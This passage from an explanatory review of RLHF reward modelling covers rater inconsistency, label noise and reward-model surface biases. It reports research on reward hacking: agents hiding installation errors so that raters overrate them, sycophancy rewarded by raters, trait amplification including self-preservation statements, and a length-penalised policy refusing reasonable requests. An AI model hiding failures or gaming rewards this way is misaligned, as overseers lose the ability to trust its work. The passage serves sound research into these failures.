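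This shows that overall ratings under-represent factual errors, but it doesn't show why. Different people rated the outputs and marked the errors, so the raters may never have noticed the errors. The marks were also less reliable for factual errors (0.64 on Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement) than for refusals (0.94). Unreliable marks make an error's effect on ratings look smaller than it is. To isolate how much weight raters give to errors, a study would have to ask the same people which errors they saw and which output they preferred.

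A rater told to put helpfulness first, as InstructGPT's raters were, can recognise a false statement and still follow the instructions correctly by choosing the output that contains it.

In the experiment on wording, the correlation between assertiveness and overall quality ratings was 0.68. Raters may like assertive writing, or may perceive good answers as more assertive. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B, trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Command 52B at the same rated quality. They offer this as preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, but the two models differ in many other ways.

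### Choices without a stable preference

People often answer survey questions even when they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many respondents gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that this also happens when people rate AI outputs. They expect it mostly on questions of value, and less where one output is clearly better.

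PRISM, a public set of rated chatbot conversations, contains 44 cases in which one person rated exactly the same exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Researchers who examined these cases judged that the rater had no real opinion in 25 of them and had formed a view on the spot in 14. These are interpretations, since the researchers could not observe what the raters were thinking.

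It is less clear how common such inconsistency is. The main text reports a difference of at least 15 points in 20% of 683 closely matched pairs from PRISM, while an appendix reports one in 55% of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. The appendix figure may include pairs with similar prompts but different replies, which could justify different scores.

The same study used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Three pairs of prompts contained what the researchers considered the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and a reworded version 0.

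Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the least consistent raters changed whether the majority judged a prompt harmful in 18.6% of cases. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistent raters err systematically towards leniency, so collecting more ratings would not average out the error.

However, their measure of inconsistency may partly create this pattern. It compares how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. Someone who gives every prompt about self-harm a score of 100 therefore counts as more consistent, and has a higher average, than someone who distinguishes mild requests from severe ones.

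The appendix describes simulated panels of five raters. On 17 prompts, panels drawn only from the more consistent half of raters gave a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone. Panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11. It is unclear how these counts relate to the 18.6%, and with panels this small, some close verdicts would flip by chance. The result shows that harm labels depend on who supplies them. It is weaker evidence that the excluded raters had no real preferences, and the researchers leave open whether excluding them would improve a reward model.

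Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly raters hold their choices. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of outputs from HH-RLHF. In four of each person's trials, Wu used the next page to show them the output they had rejected, present it as their choice and ask them to justify it. They did not report the swap in 91% of the 200 swapped trials.

Their written reasons suggest that some of them still had the original output in mind:

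| Reason given after a swap | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 9% |
| Fitted the output they had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Fitted the output they had rejected | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the participant praised a garbled answer that described Lucifer as a planet, calling its information specific and accurate.

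The experiment shows that people often fail to challenge a reversal of their choice, and sometimes defend it. That is consistent with weak preferences but doesn't prove that they had no preference. The 91% is not an error rate for training labels, because ordinary rating records the choice when the person clicks and no one swaps it afterwards. The test also depends partly on memory, since the page showed only one output. Wu did not ask participants to judge the same pair again, which would have tested more directly whether their preferences were stable.

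### The same test on AI judges

Wu gave fifteen AI judges a similar test on 200 pairs. Each judge chose an output and explained why, then received a calm message that misstated its choice. Nine judges accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33% of the time.

Some judges seem to have relied on their own earlier explanations to spot the mistake. When they had given a choice without an explanation, four of the fifteen judges accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, but six judges still detected the mistake almost every time.

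Open disagreement was much more effective. In another condition, the message said that the other output was much better and asked the judge to reconsider. Among the thirteen judges for which Wu had clean data, the median judge changed its verdict 91.4% of the time. This matters most when people discuss a verdict with a judge. In training, a judge normally scores an output without anyone arguing back.

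AI judges can also reflect one group's preferences more than another's. Jha found that three AI judges agreed with MultiPref's crowdworkers 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with its experts. How often an AI judge agrees with human raters may therefore depend on which raters a developer hired.

### What unreliable choices do to a reward model

Wu's final experiment randomly reversed some of the 160,800 human choices in HH-RLHF before training reward models on them. For a model with 86 million parameters, reversing 10% of the choices lowered accuracy on unaltered test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5 points, about a quarter of the model's advantage over guessing. Reversing 50%, which leaves no information in the labels, lowered it by 17.4 points, to chance.

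The average score gap between preferred and rejected outputs shrank faster, halving when about 16% of the choices were reversed. In a model with 2 billion parameters, it halved at about 33%.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap can shrink without a matching fall in accuracy. If raters prefer output A to output B 90% of the time, the fitted gap is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. If 30% of their choices are then reversed at random, A wins 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the time. The gap falls by 70%, to 0.66, but A still scores higher.

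If every reward gap shrank in the same proportion, exponential reweighting would move the policy less far from the starting model, and best-of-N would not change. But the corrupted labels also changed which outputs ranked higher. With 10% of choices reversed, the reward model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on uncorrupted labels, and with 30% reversed, it ranked 20% differently. Accuracy fell much less because newly correct rankings offset many of the newly wrong ones.

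Wu then used the corrupted reward models to select among up to 64 outputs for each of 200 prompts, with the uncorrupted reward model as the gold standard. The benefit of selection shrank as corruption increased and vanished at 50% corruption. The corrupted models' own scores still rose with the number of outputs, as always happens when selection keeps the highest-scoring one. This rise therefore can't be used to judge the quality of the training labels.

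Which pairs had errors also mattered. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Wu also expects unstable preferences to be most common in pairs with small gaps, because the AI judges accepted a false account of their choice more readily when their initial preference was weak.

In these experiments, Wu reversed some of the training labels but none of the test labels. A real bias, such as trust in assertive wording, would affect both sets, so test accuracy might not fall.

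## How rater errors enter the learned reward

A reward model can rank outputs correctly even when raters make many mistakes, as long as the mistakes do not favour some outputs over others. If they do, the reward model may learn the wrong order, and collecting more comparisons only makes this more likely.

### Random slips and missed errors

Suppose a rater favours output A over output B with probability P, and a slip reverses the recorded choice with probability ε. A wins if the rater favours A and doesn't slip, or favours B and does:

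P(1 − ε) + (1 − P)ε = (1 − 2ε)P + ε.

If raters prefer A with probability P = 0.8 but record the wrong choice with probability ε = 0.2, A wins 68% of comparisons instead of 80%. The fitted score gap, the logarithm of the odds, falls from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still scores higher for any ε below one half. A developer who knows ε can recover the original preference, since (0.68 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.8.

Rater slips shrink wide reward gaps proportionally more than narrow ones. Suppose slips reverse 20% of choices. If raters would otherwise choose output A over output B 99% of the time, they now choose it 79% of the time, and the reward gap, measured in log-odds, falls from 4.60 to 1.35. That is a loss of 71%, compared with 46% if they would otherwise choose A 80% of the time. A reward model fitted to such choices therefore understates how bad the worst outputs are.

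Suppose a rater compares a polished wrong answer with a plain right one. With probability c, the rater finds the error and picks the right answer. A rater who misses the error picks the polished answer 80% of the time, so the wrong answer wins with probability 0.8 × (1 − c).

| Chance of finding the error (c) | Wrong answer wins | Its fitted lead in score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 0.3 | 56% | 0.24 |
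| 0.375 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 32% | −0.75 |
| 0.9 | 8% | −2.44 |

When raters find less than 37.5% of errors (c < 0.375), the reward model gives the wrong answer the higher score. This threshold depends on how attractive the polish is, but it can't exceed 0.5 if raters always choose the correct answer after finding an error, because a rater who finds most errors will then mostly choose correctly. If raters who find the error still pick the wrong answer 20% of the time, perhaps because it is more helpful in other ways, the threshold rises from 0.375 to 0.5.

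A majority vote doesn't fix this kind of error, and a developer cannot correct for c as easily as for ε. A single slip rate might describe a rater's carelessness across a whole dataset, but c depends on how well each error is hidden. Wu tested the milder kind of error by reversing labels at random.

### From single pairs to kinds of output

Under weak optimisation, a trait spreads if outputs that have it score higher on average than outputs that don't. Shapira and colleagues work out when raters' choices produce such a reward gap for a bad trait, such as agreement with a user's false belief. Their analysis rests on mixed pairs, in which one output has the trait and the other, for the same prompt, lacks it. The mixed-pair bias statistic is

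B = average of log[P / (1 − P)],

where P is the probability that raters choose the output with the trait. The average runs over mixed pairs from the starting model.

Theorem 4 in the paper covers the ideal case, in which raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the comparisons are unlimited, and the reward model can give any output any score. The fitted difference in each mixed pair then equals the log-odds of the raters' choice, so B equals the reward gap. If every mixed pair were like the checking example with c = 0.3, B would be 0.24. The theorem also holds for other models of choice, with a different function in place of the log-odds, provided the reward model uses the same function.

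A reward model may not score wrong outputs higher on average even if raters prefer them in most comparisons. Suppose 90% of wrong outputs beat a right one in 60% of comparisons, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1%. Wrong outputs then win 54% of comparisons overall. But the log-odds of winning are 0.41 for the common kind and −4.60 for the rare kind, for a weighted average of −0.09. The reward model therefore scores wrong outputs slightly lower than right ones on average, so weak optimisation makes them rarer.

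Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen with a majority of any size, but for large majorities their construction needs extreme preferences. If wrong outputs won 80% of comparisons overall, the rare bad ones would have to win less than once in about 6.5 million comparisons. No real dataset could reveal odds that small, so in practice a large, consistent majority for the worse kind of output is still a serious warning.

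The same example shows that random slips can do harm. If raters compare only wrong outputs with right ones, and slip 20% of the time, the win rates become 56% for the common kind and 21% for the rare kind. The slips shrink the heavy losses far more than the mild wins. B therefore rises from −0.09 to +0.08, which means wrong outputs now score higher on average, even though no pair has changed order.

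Uneven checking can also let optimisation increase the share of wrong outputs even when they lose most comparisons. Suppose raters find 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones, and wrong outputs are split evenly between the two. With the choices in the checking example, obviously wrong outputs win 8% of comparisons and subtly wrong ones win 72%. Wrong outputs win only 40% overall, and B is −0.75. But the subtly wrong outputs have the highest scores, so if 30% of the starting model's outputs are wrong, optimisation at β = 1 raises that share to 36%. When raters catch some errors and miss others, the scores of wrong outputs spread widely, which makes strong selection dangerous.

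Theorem 5 deals with choices that the Bradley-Terry model cannot fit exactly. It requires that, on mixed pairs, both the true and the fitted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If d is the average absolute difference between them, then

reward gap ≥ B − d / (δ(1 − δ)).

For example, if probabilities stay between 10% and 90% and the fit is off by 2 percentage points on average, the last term is 0.22. The checking example's B of 0.24 would be just large enough to guarantee a positive gap. If probabilities ranged from 1% to 99%, the term would be 2.0, and B would have to be equivalent to winning at least 88% of comparisons. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so with a smaller B the gap may or may not be positive.

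A counterexample in the paper shows why some such condition is necessary. Two of its four outputs have the trait and two don't. Raters' choices among three of them form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce: b beats d 98% of the time, d beats c 94%, and c beats b 64%. In this example, B is 0.32, mostly because b almost always beats d, but the best-fitting scores give the trait a reward gap of −0.07. The fit is off by about 17 percentage points on mixed pairs, far too much for Theorem 5 to apply.

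Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons B may be positive for agreement with a user's false belief. Raters may choose the more supportive answer even when they know it is wrong, or they may share the misconception. A shared misconception is most likely when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the outputs. The researchers therefore conjecture that training on users' ratings of their own conversations produces more sycophancy than training on independent raters' labels, but they did not test this.

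### What the rater cannot see

A rater can reason sensibly and still reward bad behaviour if part of what happened is out of view. When an AI agent installs software, for example, the rater may see only a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who judges a log by its apparent quality, which is the average true quality of the agent runs that could have produced it, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each run is. If a given run always produces the same log, a reward model trained in the standard way on unlimited comparisons learns apparent quality instead of true quality.

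The paper defines two kinds of misjudgment. A run's overestimation error is the amount by which its apparent quality exceeds its true quality, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the amount by which its true quality exceeds its apparent quality, or again zero. Averaging these over a policy's runs gives two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher average apparent quality.
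- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower average underestimation error but a lower average true quality. It gives up real quality to make its good work visible.

Deceptive inflation, in this sense, doesn't require any intention to deceive.

Lang and colleagues prove that training on apparent quality leads to at least one of these failures whenever it changes which policies are best. For any policy, average apparent quality minus average true quality equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. A policy that is best only by apparent quality has higher apparent quality and lower true quality than one that is best only by true quality, so the difference between its two qualities is larger. It must therefore have higher overestimation or lower underestimation.

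One of the paper's examples can produce either failure. An agent has installed graphics drivers and can now try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics cards. It can stop, try with error messages shown, or try with them hidden. Stopping gives a total reward of 1, success gives 11, and a visible failure gives −4. A hidden failure gives −4 − r, where r is an extra penalty for hiding it.

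If the log mentions only the drivers, the agent may have stopped or may have hidden a failure. The rater assigns probability h to a hidden failure, so the log's apparent quality is 1 − h(5 + r). The table shows average quality for r = 1 in two situations. In one, the installation succeeds half the time; in the other, it succeeds 10% of the time and the rater is more suspicious.

| Agent's choice | True, 50% success | Apparent, h = 0.5 | True, 10% success | Apparent, h = 0.9 |
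|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install, errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the installation succeeds half the time, the agent should attempt it with errors shown, but hiding the errors looks better to the rater. This problem is called deceptive inflation. When the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the agent should stop, but a suspicious rater takes the short log as a sign of a hidden failure. The attempt with errors shown then looks best to the rater, although it usually fails, a problem called overjustification. In experiments with a simulated rater, standard training led to the same choices.

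A visible failure scores −4. Hiding a failure looks better than showing it as long as h, the rater's probability that a silent log means failure, is below 5 / (5 + r), where r is the rater's extra penalty for concealment. That threshold is 0.83 when r = 1. If the rater doesn't mind concealment in itself, r is 0 and the threshold is 1, so hiding looks better unless the rater is certain that silence means failure.

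The example keeps the rater's suspicion fixed, but once a policy always attempts the installation and hides failures, a silent log always means the installation failed. A rater who realised this would raise h to 1, and hiding failures would no longer increase the reward. Lang and colleagues show that a rater who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would judge it correctly on average. Real raters are unlikely to manage this, particularly when the policy changes during training.

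### Working back from beliefs to values

A developer who knew what the rater believed on seeing each log could learn more from the choices about what the rater really wants, but might still not learn enough. Lang and colleagues prove that choices determine the true quality of every run, up to a constant, only under a strict condition. Any change to the rewards that leaves the apparent quality of every log the same must also leave the true quality of every run the same. If some change violates this condition, no amount of data can rule that change out.

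The CUDA example fails the condition because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Suppose the rater considers the two cases equally likely. If the true value of success is 11 in both cases, the log has an apparent quality of 11. The apparent quality would also be 11 if success were worth 1 with errors shown and 21 with errors hidden. A learning system that settled on the second pair of values would hide errors, even with a perfect model of the rater's beliefs.

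In another example, the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a mathematics library, whose default settings log only errors. A silent log could mean that the installation succeeded or that the agent never attempted it. Under standard training, a rater who assumes success encourages the agent to skip the installation, while a rater who assumes no attempt encourages long logs that nobody wants to read. Here the raters' choices do contain enough information to recover true quality. Runs with unambiguous logs determine the value of making no attempt, so the only unknown is the value of a success with a silent log.

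Lang and colleagues tried both kinds of training on four versions of these examples. Standard training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three cases. In one of those three, the rater's choices did not fully determine the rewards, and they attribute the success to luck. They also prove that small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the recovered values, provided the choices would determine those values without the mistakes. This approach assumes that someone can write down the rater's beliefs, which was possible here because the examples have only a handful of possible runs.

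Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that raters think in terms of features, such as whether a proof is correct, since people don't assign probabilities to every possible run of a complex system. In their model, the true quality of an output is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the rater values it. The rater's score applies the same weights to the features the rater believes are present. The model also covers a rater who sees the whole output but lacks the skill to judge it.

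Suppose a rater values correctness at 3 and clarity at 1. A correct answer with no clarity scores 3. A clear but wrong answer that the rater believes is 80% correct scores 0.8 × 3 + 1 = 3.4, so the rater prefers it. A developer who knew what the rater believed about each answer could work out from the two scores that correctness is worth 3 and clarity 1. The developer could then give the wrong answer its proper score of 1, for clarity alone.

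If the rater always believed an answer to be exactly as correct as it was clear, every score would reflect the sum of the values the rater places on correctness and clarity, and no set of scores could separate them. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the rater's scores determine true quality. One sufficient condition is that the combinations of features the rater believes outputs have are varied enough to reconstruct, by adding and scaling, every combination that can really occur.

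Developers don't have a list of the features that raters use, let alone of what raters believe about them. Lang and Forré show that an exact list is unnecessary. A substitute model will do if it is complete and can represent every combination of values and scores that the true belief model allows. They propose building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model. The paper includes no experiment testing whether these representations capture what raters believe.

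### Bias without rater error

A reward model can be biased even when raters judge every pair correctly. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) show how this can happen when a model's better outputs share an irrelevant or harmful trait. Since comparisons don't record raters' reasons, the reward model may treat the trait as part of what makes an output good.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, so that when a prompt contained the words "can you", it wrote either a good response that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model used in place of human raters, ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best response with the worst. Only the best response mentioned "AI" in 41.2% of pairs, and only the worst did in 0.1%. A survey of human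 raters gave similar figures of 36.1% and 1.3%.

When two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings scored the response with "AI" higher in 77% of similarly matched pairs. The training data contained few good responses without the word, so the reward model had little evidence that the word was irrelevant.

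The mixed-pair statistic cannot distinguish this situation from a real preference for the word. B would be positive for mentions of "AI" because the responses that contained the word were better. A positive B shows that raters tend to choose outputs with a trait, but it does not show that the trait is why they choose them.

Optimisation then raised the share of responses containing "AI" from 19% to 100% under both PPO and DPO, and from 20% to 60% under best-of-N at N = 16. The same procedure amplified nine other traits under best-of-N, including sexist claims, promotion of Coca-Cola and statements favouring the model's own preservation.

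Hahm and colleagues ran further tests to find out what drives the effect:

- *Strength of the link*: when responses with the word were only slightly better, best-of-16 still raised their share from 11% to 33%. When they were no better, their share did not rise.
- *Independent reward models*: four existing reward models scored matched responses higher without the word, yet best-of-N still selected more responses with it. These reward models were rewarding quality, and the word came along with it.
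- *Ordinary starting models*: two models in which the word had no link to quality were trained against a biased reward model. Its use rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other.
- *Share of affected data*: in a set of otherwise ordinary comparisons, it was enough for 5% of pairs to have the word only in the winning response.

The effect on ordinary models was much smaller than in the main experiment, but it matters because it isolates the harm done by the reward model. With the engineered model, the word would have spread even if the reward model had scored everything correctly.

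The main limitation is that the researchers deliberately created the link between quality and trait, and they say it is an open question whether such links arise in normal training. Comparing only the best and worst of four responses also made the link easy to learn. Any accidental link between quality and a trait would have the same effect, so the mechanism does not require a model that schemes to influence its own training, although the term "tampering" may suggest one.

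Several existing remedies reduced the use of the word "AI", but response quality also improved less. With InfoRM and RRM, two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features, the word appeared in at most 59% and 67% of responses under PPO, but the trained policies beat the starting model only 64% and 70% of the time. With a third design, WARM, the win rate exceeded 90%, but every response contained the word. This trade-off comes partly from the experiment's design, because the starting model rarely wrote a good response to the affected prompts without mentioning "AI".

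Collecting new comparisons from the trained policy helped only after several rounds, and again reduced quality somewhat. By then, nearly all the policy's responses contained the word, so most new pairs had it in both responses and gave no information about whether it mattered. Comparisons in which the better response lacks the word would be more informative, but developers would have to know which trait to look for before they could collect them. Hahm and colleagues propose a detection method that checks whether a model's responses to a prompt form two clusters with different rewards. It correctly identified "can you" as the trigger, but its false positive rate was 56%.

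## Surface features that reward models overvalue

Hahm and colleagues deliberately linked one word to good responses. Reward models trained on ordinary comparisons also overvalue features that nobody planted, including length, a confident tone, an option's place in a list and a familiar writing style. But a longer answer may explain more, and a confident one may come from a model that knows the subject, so a correlation between a feature and the score doesn't prove bias. A better test is to change the feature without changing correctness and check whether right answers still outscore wrong ones.

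In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on five reward models. The oldest is OpenAssistant's 2023 model, which is based on DeBERTa, an earlier kind of language model. The other four are Skywork-Llama-8B, Skywork-Qwen-8B, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and AllenAI-Llama-8B. Each name gives the developer, the underlying language model and its size in billions of parameters. All four were at or near the top of RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models.

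### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to length. Raters chose longer outputs more often than shorter ones, reward models learned this pattern, and policies then learned to write more. The skew in raters' choices is small. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that always choosing the longer output matches about 57% of human choices, both in PRISM and on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots.

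Part of the preference for longer answers is justified. Bu and colleagues (2025) report that two ways of reducing a reward model's reliance on length also lowered its overall accuracy. Failures more than doubled on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer.

Fein and colleagues isolated the improper part using school mathematics problems, where padding a solution doesn't change whether it is right. For each problem, a language model wrote a wrong solution (184 words on average), a right one (171) and a verbose rewrite of the right one (477). A reward model that scores correctness should rank the right solution above the wrong one equally often, whether the right one is the original or the verbose rewrite. The table shows how often each reward model did so, before and after a correction described below.

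| Reward model | Concise | Verbose | Concise, corrected | Verbose, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model does no better than guessing on the concise solutions, but it picks the right solution 84% of the time when that solution is much longer. It would presumably pick a padded wrong solution just as often.

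The four newer models penalise verbosity, and AllenAI-Llama-8B loses 25 percentage points. Their developers curated the training data to remove the preference for long outputs, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this can overcorrect. Some of the penalty may be justified, because the language model that wrote the long versions may have added mistakes while padding them.

The newer models undervalue length on matched solutions. Across the varied outputs in RewardBench 2, however, their scores rise with length, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, so someone who saw only those correlations could conclude that the models overvalue it.

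### Expressed confidence

Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attached confidence ratings from 0 to 10 to outputs and found that reward models treated stated confidence as a sign of quality. Some preference for directness is reasonable, since a plain right answer is more useful than a hedged one. But a hedge on a wrong answer is useful too, because it warns the reader. Fein and colleagues therefore propose that a reward model capable of the task should score answers in this order:

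direct right ≥ hedged right ≥ hedged wrong ≥ direct wrong.

One test added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to short answers on four sets of questions. When the right answer carried the hedge, the reward models' accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. (The paper's text gives this as 22.6%, but its results table labels the figures as points.) The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. On mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged right answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

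Penalizing hedging might be reasonable when a reward model can't tell which answer is right, since writers hedge more when they are unsure, but this reason doesn't apply when it can. Fein and colleagues found that Skywork-Llama-8B favored direct answers almost equally in both cases. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it scored the direct version of the right answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time on questions it judged correctly and 98.6% of the time on questions it misjudged.

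### Answer position

Position here means where the correct option appears in a list within the question, not the order of the outputs, since a reward model scores each output separately. Moving an option doesn't change whether it is true, so its position shouldn't affect accuracy.

Fein and colleagues found that the position of the correct option affected all five reward models. On multiple-choice mathematics, the DeBERTa model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across the four positions. When the question listed the options in a sentence instead, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy differed by 24 points on mathematics, but only 2 points on MMLU questions, depending on whether the correct option came first or last. The DeBERTa model favoured the last option, while the newer models favoured the first.

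Fein and colleagues acknowledge that developers rarely train reward models on multiple-choice questions, but they argue that a policy could still learn the habit wherever a user gives it a list of options.

### Writing style

Reward models may also favour the style of particular language models, perhaps because their training data contained many outputs from those models. To measure this, Fein and colleagues scored 4,800 chatbot outputs for how typical they were of each of ten language models. For each output, they took its log-probability per byte under one model and subtracted the median for the other nine. A positive result means the output resembles that model's writing more than the others'.

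The correlations between typicality and reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute size. But all five reward models tended to give higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Squaring a correlation gives roughly the share of variation in score ranks that typicality accounts for, which is 1% for a correlation of 0.1 and about 14% for 0.37.

This test doesn't hold quality fixed, so it separates proper from improper preference less well than the others. Text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may be better, for example. But text typical of one Llama 2 model tended to score higher with the DeBERTa model (0.16) and lower with Skywork-Llama-8B (−0.21), so at least one of these reward models must be responding to something besides quality.

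Style can also be part of what a user asks for. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, had language models write four outputs for each of 1,097 tasks, varying traits such as formality, conciseness and technicality, then write a prompt to suit each output. One prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. A reward model that ignored the prompt would pick the fitting output 25% of the time. The best of the 24 reward models tested picked it 49% of the time. People inspected only a fifth of the data, so some labels may be debatable, but the result suggests that reward models often fail to account for the style a prompt calls for.

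### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues propose a correction that needs no retraining. Before its final layer computes a score, a reward model represents the output as a long list of numbers, its activations h. The researchers collect h for outputs that differ in the unwanted feature, such as verbose and concise right solutions. They subtract one group's average from the other's and scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction p. The correction removes the part of h that lies along p:

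h(corrected) = h − α (p · h) p,

where α is the strength of the correction, usually 1.

At full strength (α = 1), the correction makes the two groups' average activations identical, because the averages differ only along p. If the final layer is linear, their average scores also become identical, whether the reward model originally favoured verbosity or penalised it. At α = 1.5, the correction overshoots, and the gap in average score reverses direction and is half its original size.

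Equal averages don't guarantee that every pair is ranked correctly. In the length test, correction narrowed AllenAI-Llama-8B's gap from 25 points to 6, but Skywork-Llama-8B's improvement was not statistically significant. The DeBERTa model lost its advantage on verbose solutions, and its accuracy fell to about chance because its scores had depended on little besides length.

The hedging penalty responded best, falling to roughly zero on average. Skywork-Llama-8B's preference for direct answers also came to depend more on whether it could judge the question. On MMLU, it now preferred the direct version of the right answer 65% of the time on questions it could judge and 34% on those it misjudged. Position bias fell unevenly. The DeBERTa model's spread on multiple-choice mathematics dropped from 28 points to 4, while Skywork-Llama-8B's gap between first and last options dropped only from 24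 points to 19.

Correction can also remove useful information. In another test, Fein and colleagues labeled right answers as low, medium or high confidence and checked whether reward models preferred higher-confidence labels on questions they could judge. Full correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, whose preference for confident labels already carried more information about correctness.

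Fein and colleagues class sycophancy and writing style as resistant biases. Removing a direction for agreement with the user also reduced agreement with users who were right. They argue that writing style is too entangled with content for a single direction to capture.

The evidence for style is weaker. Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect each bias from the reward model's activations, removed the direction it used, and trained a second classifier. If the second classifier performs at chance, a single direction held most of the signal. For style, it scored between 0.53 and 0.54 on four of the five reward models, where 0.5 is chance. The scores for position were similar, yet they class position as correctable.

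Applying all the main corrections reduced general accuracy only slightly, from an average of 70.1% to 69.3% on RewardBench 2. This was within the 5-point loss that Fein and colleagues had set as acceptable, but that limit is lenient, since only about 5 points separated the top five models on the leaderboard.

### Correcting one bias can worsen another

Lamparth and colleagues tested the effect of training a policy on a corrected reward. They used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against Skywork-Llama-8B, subtracting λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an output. They tested three values of λ, with four random seeds for each.

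| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Free-form accuracy (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Confidence as a guide to correctness (AUC) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Outputs became shorter, as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy held steady. But at λ = 8, the policy got many more free-form trivia questions wrong, and its stated confidence in its answers rose slightly. Neither change occurred in training without the penalty, so the penalty caused both.

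Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where correcting one bias pushes optimisation towards another. They reason that a length penalty discourages hedges because hedges add words, and that the reward model already scores confident wording highly.

Their data show the harm more clearly than the mechanism. The gap between stated confidence and free-form accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, but 15 of the 19 added points came from falling accuracy and only 4 from rising confidence. An overly harsh length penalty could produce the same pattern. The researchers did not test whether the policy gained reward by sounding confident, or whether it refused more questions. They also used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%.

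By the covariance rule, a small length penalty also reduces whatever tends to increase with length, which may include accuracy or hedging. These side effects can occur even if the reward model doesn't favour confidence.

Length also correlates with other traits. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 chatbot replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter, so a length penalty might favour them, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment. Miao and colleagues (2025) tried a length penalty that Singhal and colleagues had proposed, but quality still declined late in training and the policy began refusing reasonable requests. They gave examples of these refusals but did not compare how often penalised and unpenalised policies refused such requests.

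### Testing whether a correction worked

Developers usually check a correction to a reward model on a fixed set of outputs. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this check cannot reliably show what will happen when a policy trains against the corrected reward, even if the developer knows the true quality of every output in the set.

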